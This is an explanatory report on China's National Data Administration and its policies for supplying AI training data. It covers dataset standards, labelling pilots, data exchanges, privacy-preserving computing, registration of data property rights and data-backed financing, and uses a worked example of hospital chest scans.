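# China's National Data Administration and the Governance of AI Training Data

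## What is the National Data Administration, and what may it decide?

The National Data Administration (NDA, 国家数据局) is the Chinese government agency that promotes the supply, trade and use of data. It opened in October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, and ranks one step below a full ministry. Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* lists its five departments as general affairs, policy and planning, data resources, the digital economy, and digital technology and infrastructure.

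The NDA's work matters to AI developers because models learn from data, and new sources are getting harder to find. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that leading developers have largely used up the open web. The scarce data that remains is held by companies and institutions, and includes operating records, closed databases, and readings from machines and sensors. The NDA wants to bring such data into use, but it does not regulate most of what happens to the data afterwards. Much of that work belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, personal information and generative AI services. A developer can therefore do what the NDA encourages and still break a rule enforced by another agency.

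### Origin and mandate

The State Council, China's cabinet, proposed the agency in March 2023 as part of a wider reorganisation of Party and state bodies, and the national legislature approved the plan that month. Liu Liehong became director on 28 July. The agency opened on 25 October, as Xinhua reported in *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023). Liu still held the post in late November 2026, when he toured universities and a computing centre in Harbin, according to Yicai's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏赴黑龙江省调研数字中国建设工作* (2026).

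The NDA's mandate is one paragraph of the reorganisation plan, which DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023) provides in English. The NDA coordinates work on the basic rules for data, plans how the country pools, shares and exploits its data resources, and plans "Digital China", the programme for digitising government and the economy. The plan also moved existing tasks to the new agency. The CAC handed over drafting the Digital China programme, promoting smart cities and digital public services, and coordinating the exchange of information between industries and departments. The NDRC handed over planning for the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the layout of digital infrastructure and the building of a basic system for data as an economic input.

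Under the official explanation issued with the plan in State Councillor Xiao Jie's name, the existing arrangements for data security and for supervising data in each industry were to stay broadly as they were. This condition accounts for most of the limits on what the NDA can do. The China Project's *China’s new National Data Bureau*, an analysis from the same month, read the reform as an attempt to separate responsibility for economic growth from responsibility for security. China's leaders chose not to gather the security powers into a single national data protection authority. The same analysis also saw the reform as a check on the CAC, which had expanded from online content into areas such as rural digitisation. That is an outsider's inference about motive, but it is consistent with the list of transferred tasks.

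### The policy it inherited

The agency took over a policy that was already several years old. Officials had called data a "basic strategic resource" in the 2016 five-year plan. In April 2020, according to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named data a factor of production, a basic input to the economy like land, labour, capital and technology. Chinese policy documents call it the "data element" (数据要素). By classifying data this way, the government committed itself to building a data market, which requires rules on who may sell what.

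China's first full attempt at a basic system of rules for data came in December 2022, in a twenty-item document usually called the Data Twenty Articles. CSET's *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council on Constructing* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the text. The document covers property rights in data, trading (including on state-supervised data exchanges), the division of income, and security. It is a policy document, not a statute, and its last item calls for more research on legislation about data property rights.

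The Articles' central device is three-rights separation, which divides the useful powers over data into a right to hold data resources, a right to process and use data, and a right to operate data products, which means exploiting them commercially. Different parties can hold different rights in the same data simultaneously. The Articles leave aside who owns the data. The Commission's staff compare this arrangement with urban land in China, which the state owns and leases out, so that users trade the right to use a plot while the state keeps the title. The comparison is limited because the owner of the land is known.

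### Three rights in a hospital scan

Hospital data can be turned into a dataset and licensed to an AI developer without anyone having to establish who owns the data. Suppose a public hospital has stored 100,000 chest scans. It has the right to hold them, so it controls who gets access. It contracts with a data firm that removes names, corrects the diagnoses attached to each image and puts the files into one format. The contract gives the firm a right to process and use the scans. The clean dataset is a new product, and if the firm also has the right to operate it, the firm can license it to an AI developer. The developer trains a diagnostic model under that licence, which lets it use the dataset but not resell it unless the contract allows.

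The real arrangement would be more restrictive, because the scans fall into two of the categories for which the Articles set special terms. They are public data, since a public institution produced them while providing a service. For public data, the Articles favour supplying models, checks and other services over releasing raw files, on the principle that data should be "available but not visible". Under a strict reading, the developer would train inside a system that the hospital or its contractor controls. The scans are also personal information, so the developer may process them only as the law allows and patients have authorised. The Articles rule out blanket authorisation and forced consent, encourage anonymisation, and suggest trying out trustees who would oversee the use of personal data on individuals' behalf.

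The Articles promise "data sources" the right to obtain, copy and transfer the data they generate, but do not settle whether a patient or a hospital generates a chest scan. Their guiding principle on income is that those who invest and contribute should benefit, and they mention exploring ways to share income from personal data without fixing any share. The Commission's staff conclude that, at least in the short run, the gains will go to whoever collects or processes the data rather than to the people whose activities produced it. That seems right for the hospital case, because the firm and the developer have contracts while the patient has only a consent form. The Articles also do not address what happens if a patient objects after a developer has trained a model on their scan.

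The gap over ownership is also a problem for companies because, as the Commission's staff point out, a business that has built a dataset has no assurance that its way of earning from it will last. In July 2026 the NDA published trial guidelines for registering data property rights. Authorised reviewers examine how an applicant collected or processed its data, then affirm its rights to hold, use and manage them. Local governments run separate pilot registers that treat data as intellectual property. According to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026), these registers give the holder evidence of its claim to a processed dataset, but not ownership of the raw data. Our data firm could therefore obtain a certificate for its cleaned scans without settling who owns the original scans.

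### Who decides what

Even if their contract satisfies the NDA's policy, the hospital and the developer still have other agencies to satisfy. Atlantic Council (2026) describes health data in China as both an economic resource and a national security asset, overseen by several agencies with overlapping authority. Many agencies share responsibility for other data too. In 2022, one Chinese political representative counted 15 government groups involved in regulating data, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in OODA Loop's *Will China’s Newly Formed National Data Administration Mine Data for Economic Growth*.

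The Data Security Law, National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), puts a central leadership body for national security, which ranks above all of these agencies, in charge of deciding and coordinating security policy. Below that level, the CAC has the widest reach. It leads on cybersecurity reviews and data transfers abroad, and it led the writing of the rules for generative AI services. It also shares enforcement of personal information law. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a law firm's monthly update, reported growing enforcement by the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, particularly against apps. It did not name the NDA among the enforcers.

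The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises data security in manufacturing, telecommunications and radio. Its draft penalty guidelines, *工业和信息化领域数据安全行政处罚裁量指引（试行）（征求意见稿）*, name the ministry and its local counterparts as the bodies that punish breaches in those fields. If the developer wanted to add medical textbooks to its scans, the National Copyright Administration would be the agency responsible for copyright, and a right to "use data" under the Articles would not amount to a copyright licence.

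Provincial data bureaus turn national policy into working rules. For example, the Chongqing Municipal Administration of Big Data Application and Development's *重庆市公共数据资源登记管理实施办法（试行）* (2025) sets out trial local measures for registering public data. It was issued together with trial measures on licensing companies to exploit the data. The bureau also organises the drafting of the city's regulations on big data and AI, according to the Chongqing Municipal Government's *Chongqing Municipal Administration of Big Data Application and Development* (2026).

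The NDA does not decide whether to release a particular body of public data either. Under the national trial norms, *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）*, local governments at or above the county level and the national ministries for each industry may license out the data they lawfully hold. If they obtained the data from another department, they need that department's consent. The NDA can urge a health authority to open its archives, but under the norms the authority decides whether to do so.

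### Instruments without penalties

The NDA works mostly by publishing documents. It writes plans, such as the one for high-quality industry datasets that it released on 8 June 2026 after a week of public comment on the draft in April (CSET, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial*, 2026). It also issues "opinions", a form of policy guidance. The agency released the latest, a draft on data rules for AI, for comment on 26 November 2026 (高, Xinhua, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, 2026). It promotes the approaches it favours through pilots, competitions and collections of model cases. Technical standards also matter to developers because they can determine what counts as a usable dataset. The national guide to data standards, *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, set a goal of more than 30 basic standards by the end of 2026, with training datasets among the subjects.

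The agency also has two stronger tools. The first is a national survey of data resources, which it drew up in January 2025 with the approval of the National Bureau of Statistics (National Data Administration, *全国数据资源统计调查制度*, 2025). Companies and public bodies in the survey must answer truthfully and on time, but this duty comes from the Statistics Law, not from the NDA's own powers. The second tool appears in the draft registration guidelines, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration*. Under the draft, the national data authority selects the bodies that may register data rights. To become one, a company needed paid-in capital of at least RMB 100 million, according to the text in the National Law Review.

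The founding text does not give the NDA power to fine a private AI developer, suspend a service or withdraw a licence. Its verbs are "coordinate", "plan" and "advance". It does not mention rule-making, but that does not prove that the NDA cannot make rules that bind developers. The national measures on registering public data carry the names of both the NDRC and the NDA, and Chongqing's bureau cites them among the requirements that its local measures follow. The NDA probably relies on its parent ministry, the NDRC, when it wants a document to have authority, and on the CAC, MIIT and the police to penalise breaches.

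The central government has since set up a state-owned company, China National Data Group, to develop and use data resources. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026) reported its inauguration on 20 October 2026. Its shareholders include the State Council, the three big telecoms operators and the two national grid companies, according to 长安街知事's *新央企董事长、总经理亮相* (2026). Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, came directly from the NDA, where he had been a deputy director since December 2023. Because of who owns it, the company may be able to obtain by contract some of the data that the NDA can only request.

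### The "Data Element ×" plan

The "Data Element ×" three-year action plan for 2024–2026, dated 31 December 2023, is the fullest example of the NDA's method. *“三年行动计划”发布* (夏, 解 and 吴, 2024), a note by lawyers for the firm Han Kun, called it the agency's first programmatic document. The multiplication sign stands for the idea that data gain value when one industry reuses what another collected. The plan covers 12 fields, from manufacturing and farming to health care and weather services. Its targets for the end of 2026 were more than 300 exemplary uses of data, annual growth of over 20 percent in the data industry, and a doubling of data trading.

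CSET's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×* (2026) lists sixteen signatories besides the NDA, including the CAC, MIIT, the science ministry, the National Health Commission and the central bank. Their signatures matter because the NDA has no hospitals, banks or factories under its direction, and the plan leaves concrete measures to the ministry in charge of each industry. The plan also calls for ministries and localities to run pilots on how three-rights separation should work in practice, so a year after the Data Twenty Articles, the government was still looking for a way to apply them.

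CSET's introduction to its translation of the plan highlights the training of AI models for particular sectors, but only three of the plan's 23 items mention large models. The science item calls for mining scientific data and literature to build text collections and basic datasets for training large models. The culture item encourages companies to develop cultural models, using a database that would link the holdings of cultural institutions. The data supply item asks research institutes and leading companies to set up shared repositories in fields such as science, culture and transport, and to build "high-quality training datasets" from them. The health item would let public hospitals share data with insurers and care providers, within the law, but does not mention training models. Scientific literature and cultural works include much copyrighted material, but the plan does not discuss copyright,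 and the National Copyright Administration did not sign it.

The agency reports that it beat its main target early. In June 2026, NDA official Luan Jie told reporters that the agency had identified 760 typical uses of data in 11 industries and released 417 model cases, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). The NDA picked and counted these examples itself, and many have little to do with training models. The Commission's staff describe one published case, a government platform that pools geographic data so that companies can build mapping services on it.

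## How does the agency try to increase the supply of training data?

The NDA holds little of the data that AI developers want, so it has to get others to supply that data. It has defined what a good training dataset is, recruited lead companies and cities to build such datasets, and promoted the data-labeling industry. It also publishes running totals of the number of datasets and their volume, which are the main public evidence on whether the policy works.

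### What counts as a high-quality dataset

Official documents call the product a "high-quality dataset" (高质量数据集). According to Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026), China's national committee on data standards defined the term in August 2025 as a collection of data that has been collected and processed, that developers can use directly to build and train AI models, and that effectively improves a model's performance. Because of the last condition, whether a dataset qualifies can depend on the model it is used to train. The 100,000 chest scans in the hospital example might improve a model trained on few such images but not one already trained on millions.

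The committee also sorts datasets by the expertise needed to interpret them and rates their sensitivity. General knowledge datasets need no specialist background and come from encyclopaedias and internet platforms. Industry general knowledge datasets need professional training and come from academic papers, industry reports and official documents. The committee rates both as low in sensitivity. Industry professional knowledge datasets need working experience and come from an organisation's internal business systems, and the committee rates them as highly sensitive. This last category would presumably include the hospital's scans and most of the company and institutional data that the NDA wants to bring into use, so the data developers most lack is also the riskiest to release.

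### How a dataset passes

The committee's documents provide for static tests, which examine the data itself, and dynamic tests, which examine how a model performs with it. For the scans, a static test would check that every image has a diagnosis and that the files share one format. A dynamic test might compare two versions of the same diagnostic model, one trained with the scans and one without, on images that neither has seen.

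The dynamic test is closer to the official definition, but its result depends on which model and test images the examiner picks. It is also a small part of the scheme. *National Technical Committee 609 on Data of Standardization Administration of China* (2025), a set of slides from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the committee's secretariat, lists 17 indicators under documentation, data quality and model application. Most concern things like complete instructions, clean content and accurate labels, and only "model adaptability" is clearly about the model.

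These rules are still provisional. The August 2025 texts are "technical documents", which the committee uses to build agreement before it writes national standards. In July 2026 NDA director Liu Liehong was still promising to speed up national standards on dataset formats, quality testing and labelling (张 2026, *国家数据局局长刘烈宏*). Liu wants data to carry a machine-readable description of what it means. Making every ministry and company store its data in the same way would, in his view, be too expensive and often unrealistic. If one hospital records the width of a lesion in millimetres and another in centimetres, software could read the two descriptions and convert the figures without either hospital having to rebuild its records.

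*人工智能高质量数据集建设指南* (July 2025), a guide from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Tsinghua University and an industry alliance, reported that many institutions that were supposed to build datasets did not know which ones they needed, how to build them or how to judge their quality. A month later, CAICT helped to write the NDA's own guidelines for building datasets, which set out six steps from defining the need to validating the data on a model, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

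After the guidelines were issued, *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (September 2025), from the state institute for the industrial internet, still described the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset as unclear and the grading standards as incomplete. *构建企业级人工智能高质量数据集* (2025), by CAICT researchers, also listed the lack of evaluation methods among the main problems with China's AI datasets and proposed some.

### The industry dataset plan

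The plan that the NDA released in June 2026 applies this definition to the wider economy. Unlike the "Data Element ×" plan, it was issued by the NDA alone, and it is addressed to the provincial data departments. Yicai's *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026) contains the Chinese text.

The plan has six "actions". The first three expand the supply of datasets, improve labelling and raise quality. The others promote the use of datasets in industry, set up their management (including a national catalogue, copyright and ethics), and make them assets that companies can trade and borrow against.

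The plan names 19 sectors, including scientific research, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance, health care and education. It also names five "innovation areas": the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), embodied AI, intelligent driving, the "smart ocean" and biomanufacturing. The April draft, in CSET's translation, had 18 sectors, and the final text adds social credit. Hoffman sees the inclusion of social credit and public security as a sign that the plan also serves the Party's aims of social control. The plan does not describe what the datasets for these two sectors would contain, so her reading rests mainly on how the state already uses such systems.

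"Chain leaders" (链主), the dominant organisations in a supply chain, do much of the dataset building. In 2025 the NDA and 26 ministries and commissions selected 72 of them and assigned 140 dataset-building tasks, according to 高 (2025) in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The 2026 plan supports them in forming consortia with their suppliers and customers, and encourages them to open the resulting datasets to smaller firms. A large carmaker has the bargaining power to collect fault records from its parts suppliers, but it also has good reasons to keep the combined records from rivals. The plan only encourages sharing, and an obligation might be necessary. Some local governments also provide funding. Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, pays up to 5 million yuan towards a good dataset project, according to 翁 (2026) in *赋能千行百业 高质量数据集供需对接活动在厦举办*.

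The plan calls for different data at different stages of AI development. Models need broad collections of text, code, images, audio, video and sensor readings for initial training, and more specialised material for fine-tuning and testing. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the plan calls for records of complex planning, long chains of reasoning and decisions. For robots, it calls for recordings of real machines handling real objects.

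Under the plan, a "data flywheel" would keep the supply of data growing. A practical use creates a need for certain data, the data improves a model, the model goes into service, and its use generates more data. In the hospital example, a radiologist who corrects the diagnostic model's mistakes would produce labelled examples for its next version. The loop requires a model that is already good enough for doctors to use, and permission to reuse their corrections. It favours whoever runs the model, because they see the corrections.

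Where real data is rare or expensive, the plan calls for synthetic data, which is generated by a model or simulation. For example, a power company can simulate transformer explosions to train a model to predict them, because real ones are too rare to provide enough examples. The model may learn the simulation's errors, so its results on real cases matter more than the volume of data generated. The plan also calls for research into the problems that synthetic data raises, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute lists a document on synthesis technology as under development.

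The plan also promises "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition" (一次测评、全国互认). Testing bodies would adopt the same methods and tools, so that a supplier in Guizhou could test a dataset once and show the result to a buyer in Shanghai. This could save money on static checks, but it would save less on dynamic ones, because a buyer with a different model may still need to test whether the data helps that model. The final text adds a provision, missing from the draft, that officials are to cite the dataset standards in industrial policy, government procurement and tenders. A company may therefore have to meet the standards to win a public contract, even though they are voluntary.

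*The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) presents the plan as China's response to a looming global shortage of training data. The plan's goals for the end of 2028 contain no numbers, so they don't specify how much of the shortage it should close. They call for "a batch" of datasets that cover key fields and have proved useful in practice, along with batches of applications, companies, experts, tools and standards. Local officials therefore have no volume target that they could meet by collecting poor data, but the NDA can also declare success in 2028 with almost any result.

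### Labelling moves from clerks to experts

Many models learn from labels, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan or the outline drawn around a pedestrian in a street scene. The government set out its labelling policy in opinions dated 26 December 2024, which the National Development and Reform Commission (2025) published in January with the NDA and the ministries of finance and of human resources. The opinions define the labelling industry broadly, including filtering, cleaning and quality checks. They target compound annual growth of more than 20 percent by 2027. Growth of exactly 20 percent a year for three years would make the industry about 73 percent larger.

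To create demand, the opinions direct officials to compile a directory of public data for labelling and to add labelling services to government procurement. To increase supply, they offer tax breaks, research funding, vouchers for data and computing, and new professional qualifications. CSET's introduction to the translation notes that the government imagines a high-tech industry with educated staff, in place of large numbers of poorly paid annotators. The opinions single out several techniques for research, including "4D labelling" and tools for experts to label chains of thought, so the introduction's remark that the policy names no specific techniques to prioritise is a little unfair.

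Seven cities run the first data-labelling pilots: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By the end of June 2026, they had labelled over 119 petabytes (PB) of data and had about 140,000 people working on it, according to 吴 and 刘 (2026), in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*. The volume was about 40 percent higher than at the end of 2025, when it was just over 85 PB.

The April draft of the industry dataset plan warned regions that wanted to join against low-level duplication and blindly following the trend, but the final text dropped the warning. *福厦入选国家第二批数据标注先行先试城市* (尤, 2026) reported that the NDA had named 32 more labelling cities by mid-September. The cities are supposed to specialise, with Fuzhou working on data from drones and Xiamen on ports and supply chains. Xiamen and five other places working on transport have also pledged to share experts and build datasets together.

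The plan calls for software to do more of the routine labelling. A model can propose labels for a person to correct, a person can label data for a model to check, or one model can label and another check, with no human annotator. Specialists would concentrate on work that requires professional judgment, and the plan proposes a certification scheme for them. For example, a basic label records that a scan shows pneumonia, while an expert's label might also record which part of the lung looked abnormal and why the radiologist ruled out other diseases, so that a model could learn the reasoning as well as the answer.

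The plan also encourages new graduates to take up labelling through flexible work, but the simple tasks a beginner could do are the most likely to be automated.

### Ten million hours for robots

Training data is scarcer for robots than for chatbots, because the internet has plenty of text but almost no recordings of the forces and joint positions involved in tasks such as folding a shirt. CAICT estimates that foundation models for embodied AI need roughly 10 million hours of real training data, according to the ChinaTechNews article *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026). Between 100,000 and 1 million hours of high-quality data exist worldwide, so the need is roughly 10 to 100 times the supply.

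China already has more than 70 training grounds where robots collect such data, and 46 more are planned or under construction. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, about the working time of one full-time employee, 70 grounds with 64 robots each could fill a gap of 9 million hours in about a year. However, many of those hours would be repetitive or faulty, and about 86 percent of the grounds focus on manufacturing, so their data is of little use for training robots to work in kitchens or hospital wards. Data from one robot may also be of limited use to another with different arms and sensors. Common standards could at least make recordings from different robots easier to combine.

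Around the end of August 2026, seven companies asked the NDA for common standards and public data infrastructure. On 10 September, Liu chaired a meeting with research institutes, the retailer JD.com and several robotics companies. ChinaTechNews reported afterwards that the NDA "will write standards". The agency's own statement, in Yicai's *国家数据局：适时推动具身智能数据标准建设，积极支持企业加大数据投入* (2026), was more cautious. The NDA said it would promote standards for embodied AI data "at an appropriate time" (适时), but gave no date. It also said it would guide local governments and support companies that invest more in data. The China Electronics Standardization Institute's list from November 2025 already had three entries on embodied AI data, including one on data collection at training grounds.

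### The official count

The NDA's totals have risen quickly. Hoffman quotes the first total from the agency's 2025 guidelines, 高 reports the second from its annual work conference, and the latest comes from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The average sizes below are calculated from the rounded totals, with 1 PB equal to 1,000 terabytes (TB).

| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size | Source |
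|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 PB | about 11.4 TB | Hoffman |
| End of 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 PB | about 8.9 TB | 高 |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 PB | about 13.0 TB | Xinhua |

In the year to mid-2026, the number of datasets grew about 3.4 times and their total volume about 3.9 times. The number nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, while the average size fell. In the first half of 2026, the number rose by only 20 percent, but the volume rose by 76 percent. If the older datasets stayed the same size, the 20,000 new ones averaged almost 34 TB each, compared with 7.5 TB for those added in the previous six months. Video and robot recordings could explain the larger average, as could additions to existing datasets.

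Most of the 2026 increase came in a single quarter. Xinhua reported growth of more than 60 percent since the end of March, which implies a total of less than about 980 PB then and an increase of nearly 590 PB in three months. The NDA opened a national dataset platform for trial use in the same quarter. Some of the increase may therefore be old data that officials had not counted before, though no one can check this from the published figures.

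Volume is a poor measure of quality. If each of the hospital's scans takes up 20 megabytes, all 100,000 come to 2 TB. Saving them in a less compressed format could double that without adding any diagnoses, and copying them would double it again. A small set of difficult cases with careful expert labels might improve the model more than either change. The same objection applies to the official claim that the datasets are 547 times the size of the National Library of China's digital collection, because a petabyte can hold far more books as text than hours of video.

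The totals also do not show how many datasets meet the official definition. The NDA counted the first 35,000 before the standards committee issued its testing documents, so those datasets could not yet have passed the tests. The later announcements do not give the number of datasets that passed or explain what counts as one dataset.

### Are models using the data?

By the end of 2025, the seven labelling cities had "served" the development of 260 models, according to 高. This is the closest thing to a national figure on use, and it is evidence that developers want labelling. It does not identify the models or show whether the labelled data improved them or whether anyone now uses them. It also covers only the labelling cities, not the 100,000 datasets in the national count.

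The NDA has begun to ask for better evidence. At a meeting on 27 October 2026, it told the labelling cities and lead organisations to judge their work by how well applications perform. It also wants a map of the datasets that users need, and plans to track what happens to datasets after they pass a quality test, according to TMTPost's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会* (2026). Such tracking could eventually fill the gap in the statistics. Paid use would be another useful sign, since a company that pays for a dataset probably expects it to help. In July the agency said it still had to bring about paid use, as 吴 and 刘 reported.

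For now, officials are introducing data suppliers to potential users. At an event in Xiamen on 11 November, ten suppliers, including a cancer hospital and a bus manufacturer, presented datasets. Four users, including the battery maker CATL and the photo-app company Meitu, described what they needed. 翁 reported nearly 500 participants and several rounds of talks, but mentioned no completed sale.

The NDA had held its own meeting in the city the day before. It concluded that model companies' concern has shifted from whether data exists to whether there is enough high-quality data of the right kind, according to Yicai's *高质量数据集和数据标注先行先试现场会在厦门市召开* (2026). The agency now lists defining the need as the first of four stages in building a dataset, followed by data governance, expert labelling and quality testing. The NDA's summary of what companies want is hard to reconcile with a count that gives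 every petabyte equal weight.

Beijing publishes lists of wanted datasets with specific technical requirements. One entry in *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) requires recordings of robot hands in which sensor timestamps differ by no more than 16 milliseconds. Another requires motion-capture errors of less than a millimetre. The third batch, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes a request for robot and first-person video data that specifies 99 percent labelling accuracy and requires the supplier to obscure faces. A supplier could add many petabytes to the national total without meeting any of these requests.

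## How does data reach AI developers, and who can watch it move?

An AI developer can get access to a finished dataset through a private contract, a data exchange, a government body that opens or licenses its data, or a trusted data space. A trusted data space is a shared technical system where parties use one another's data under agreed controls. Most data in China still moves by private contract, according to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The routes differ in what the developer receives and in who else has a record of the deal.

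### Contracts and exchanges

If the data firm in the hospital example has the right to license its cleaned chest scans, the simplest route is to find a developer itself, agree with it on a price and on what it may train, and send a copy. The industry dataset plan also encourages holders to swap data for other data or for models, so the hospital could accept a diagnostic tool in return for access to its scans. Neither side has to announce the deal, which suits companies that don't want rivals to know what they are training on.

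On a data exchange, a state-supervised marketplace, the firm lists the dataset for any registered company to find. The exchange verifies both parties, logs the transaction, and can put them in touch with specialists who clean data, value it or review its legality. An exchange may also register a deal struck elsewhere, which makes it harder to tell from the statistics how much exchanges sell. GMT8 Press' *For the first time in our country, we have clarified the cultivation* (2026) reported in February that the government would also cultivate two other kinds of go-between, platform companies and data merchants.

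### Open and licensed public data

Chinese local and provincial governments had put 478,205 datasets on 257 open platforms by 2025, according to a Fudan University count that the Commission's staff cite. The data is free, though some platforms ask users to register with a China-based account. The staff report that 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, before nearly all of the NDA's work. They don't explain how bad the gaps were. A traffic table missing a few days could still be useful for training, but one without column names might not be.

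More valuable public data usually reaches developers through a licensed operator. A government body gives a company the right, sometimes exclusive, to build products from its data, and developers buy from that company. Exclusive licences can bring in money for local governments, but they let one firm charge monopoly prices for information that taxpayers paid to collect. In its 2026 work plan, the NDA calls on localities to set up ways of pricing licensed public data.

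### Training on scans that stay in the hospital

Privacy-preserving computing lets a developer compute on data without receiving the original data. The NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), issued jointly with the NDA and the industry ministry, describe such data as "available but invisible" and list several techniques for doing this.

One of them is federated learning. The developer sends its diagnostic model to two hospitals, and each trains a copy on its own scans. The hospitals return only the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The developer averages the two sets of parameters, usually giving more weight to the hospital with more data. If one hospital has 100,000 scans and the other 50,000, each new parameter is two-thirds of the first hospital's value plus one-third of the second's. The developer sends the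 averaged model back to the hospitals and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

Secure multi-party computation often splits secrets into random pieces. Three hospitals, for example, could use it to find their total number of pneumonia cases without sharing their individual counts. A hospital with 120 cases splits that number into 500, −430 and 50, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their counts. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no single piece reveals any hospital's count. Training a model this way takes a vast number of such operations. A third technique, the trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a processor that decrypts the data internally and runs only approved code.

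A trusted data space combines such techniques with rules that software can enforce. The hospital might let one named developer train one model on a particular server until December, and forbid copying. The NDRC's guidelines support spaces for companies, industries and cities, while spaces for personal data and cross-border use are still exploratory. The national infrastructure around these spaces is also unfinished. Pilots run through 2026, and the main structure is due by 2029.

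These methods have drawbacks for the buyer. In 2022, DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* called privacy computing promising but computationally intensive. A developer that can't look through the scans also has trouble spotting wrong labels, so it depends more on the supplier's quality tests. Patients aren't fully protected either, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, which then leave the hospital with it.

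### A certificate for the seller

Whichever route a developer uses, it needs to know that the seller had the right to sell the data. The trial registration guidelines that the NDA published on 4 July 2026 are meant to settle this once, so that each new buyer doesn't have to repeat the legal review. MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) said the guidelines aim to reduce repeated compliance checks and make trading cheaper.

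Registration is voluntary. Under the guidelines, the data firm would submit a description and sample of its dataset, along with evidence of where the data came from and what rights the firm has to it. An approved registrar reviews the file and normally posts the main details for five working days so that others can object. The certificate generally lasts up to five years. The firm can use it as proof in a sale, a loan application, its accounts or a dispute. Exchanges may not repeat the review or charge for it again without good reason.

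The rules for particular kinds of data matter more to AI developers:

- **Commissioned work.** A contractor that processes data for someone else can't register rights in the result unless the law or the contract provides otherwise. Our data firm would therefore need a clause in its contract with the hospital before it could register the cleaned scans.
- **Scraped data.** A company that collects public web data automatically can register the rights to hold and use it, provided that it didn't break into a network, disrupt the service, defeat effective technical protections or harm others' lawful rights. It can register the right to sell a product made from the data only if the product doesn't substantially replace the source's own.
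- **Public data.** Data that Party and government bodies collect in their duties is not eligible. Products that a licensed operator makes from public data are, once the operator has entered them on the separate public data register.

The certificate is weaker than a land title because several parties can hold the same right in the same data. China IP Law Update noted that the April draft proposed no new enforcement right. Certificates are still in demand. Zhejiang province had issued over 31,000 under its parallel "data intellectual property" scheme by April 2026, from more than 80,000 applications, according to China IPR. Those figures don't show how many of the datasets were sold.

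### From the balance sheet to the bond market

Since January 2024, Ministry of Finance rules have let companies record data as an asset. Data for licensing or internal use counts as an intangible asset, and data for sale counts as inventory. If the data firm spent 2 million yuan preparing the scans, it would have to record the whole sum as an expense immediately under international and US standards. Under the Chinese rules, it can record a 2 million yuan asset and, if it expects to license the scans for five years, spread the cost at 400,000 yuan a year.

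Companies initially value the data at what it cost to produce, which may be far from what a developer would pay. The amounts are also small. As of December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland exchanges had recorded a total of 3.8 billion yuan of data, according to the Commission's staff, an average of about 28 million yuan each. Another 417 unlisted companies had recorded data by March 2026, more than 300 of them local state-owned firms.

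The industry dataset plan aims to turn such assets into income. It encourages suppliers to list datasets on exchanges and to move from one-off sales to subscriptions, custom orders and live connections that deliver data on request. A subscription would suit a hospital that adds new scans every month.

The plan also proposes exploring prices based on tokens, the small units of text, often word fragments, that a language model processes. Buyers could then compare datasets by unit price, but token counts measure quantity, not quality. At a single price per token, a 500,000-token medical textbook would cost 100 times as much as a radiologist's 5,000-token explanation of the hardest cases, even if the explanation improved the model more. The plan has no formula for adjusting the price for quality or for counting tokens in images.

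Its financing ideas go further and include loans against datasets, contributing data in exchange for shares, data trusts, insurance and securitisation. In an ordinary securitisation, a company bundles assets that produce steady payments, such as car loans, and sells investors securities repaid from those payments. A data securitisation would repay investors from income such as the licence fees from our scans.

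The plan is dated 3 June 2026. Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026) reports, citing two investment bankers, that exchanges told underwriters the same day to pause new filings for data-backed securities. The NDA published its encouragement of securitisation five days later.

Regulators worried that local government financing vehicles, companies that borrow on behalf of local governments, were using data to disguise debt. According to the AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with its article *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026), 21 data-based financial products had raised 15.4 billion yuan since the start of 2026, compared with 4.59 billion yuan from 11 products in 2025. Many relied on outside guarantees rather than on income from data. According to the article, the first widely recognised product had a top credit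 rating largely because a bank guaranteed it.

The halt was temporary, and data could still support a loan. But lenders need evidence of what a dataset earns, and few datasets have a sales record. One financing vehicle in Zhejiang hoped to raise money using data from its car parks but did not get past the legal review.

### How much data changes hands?

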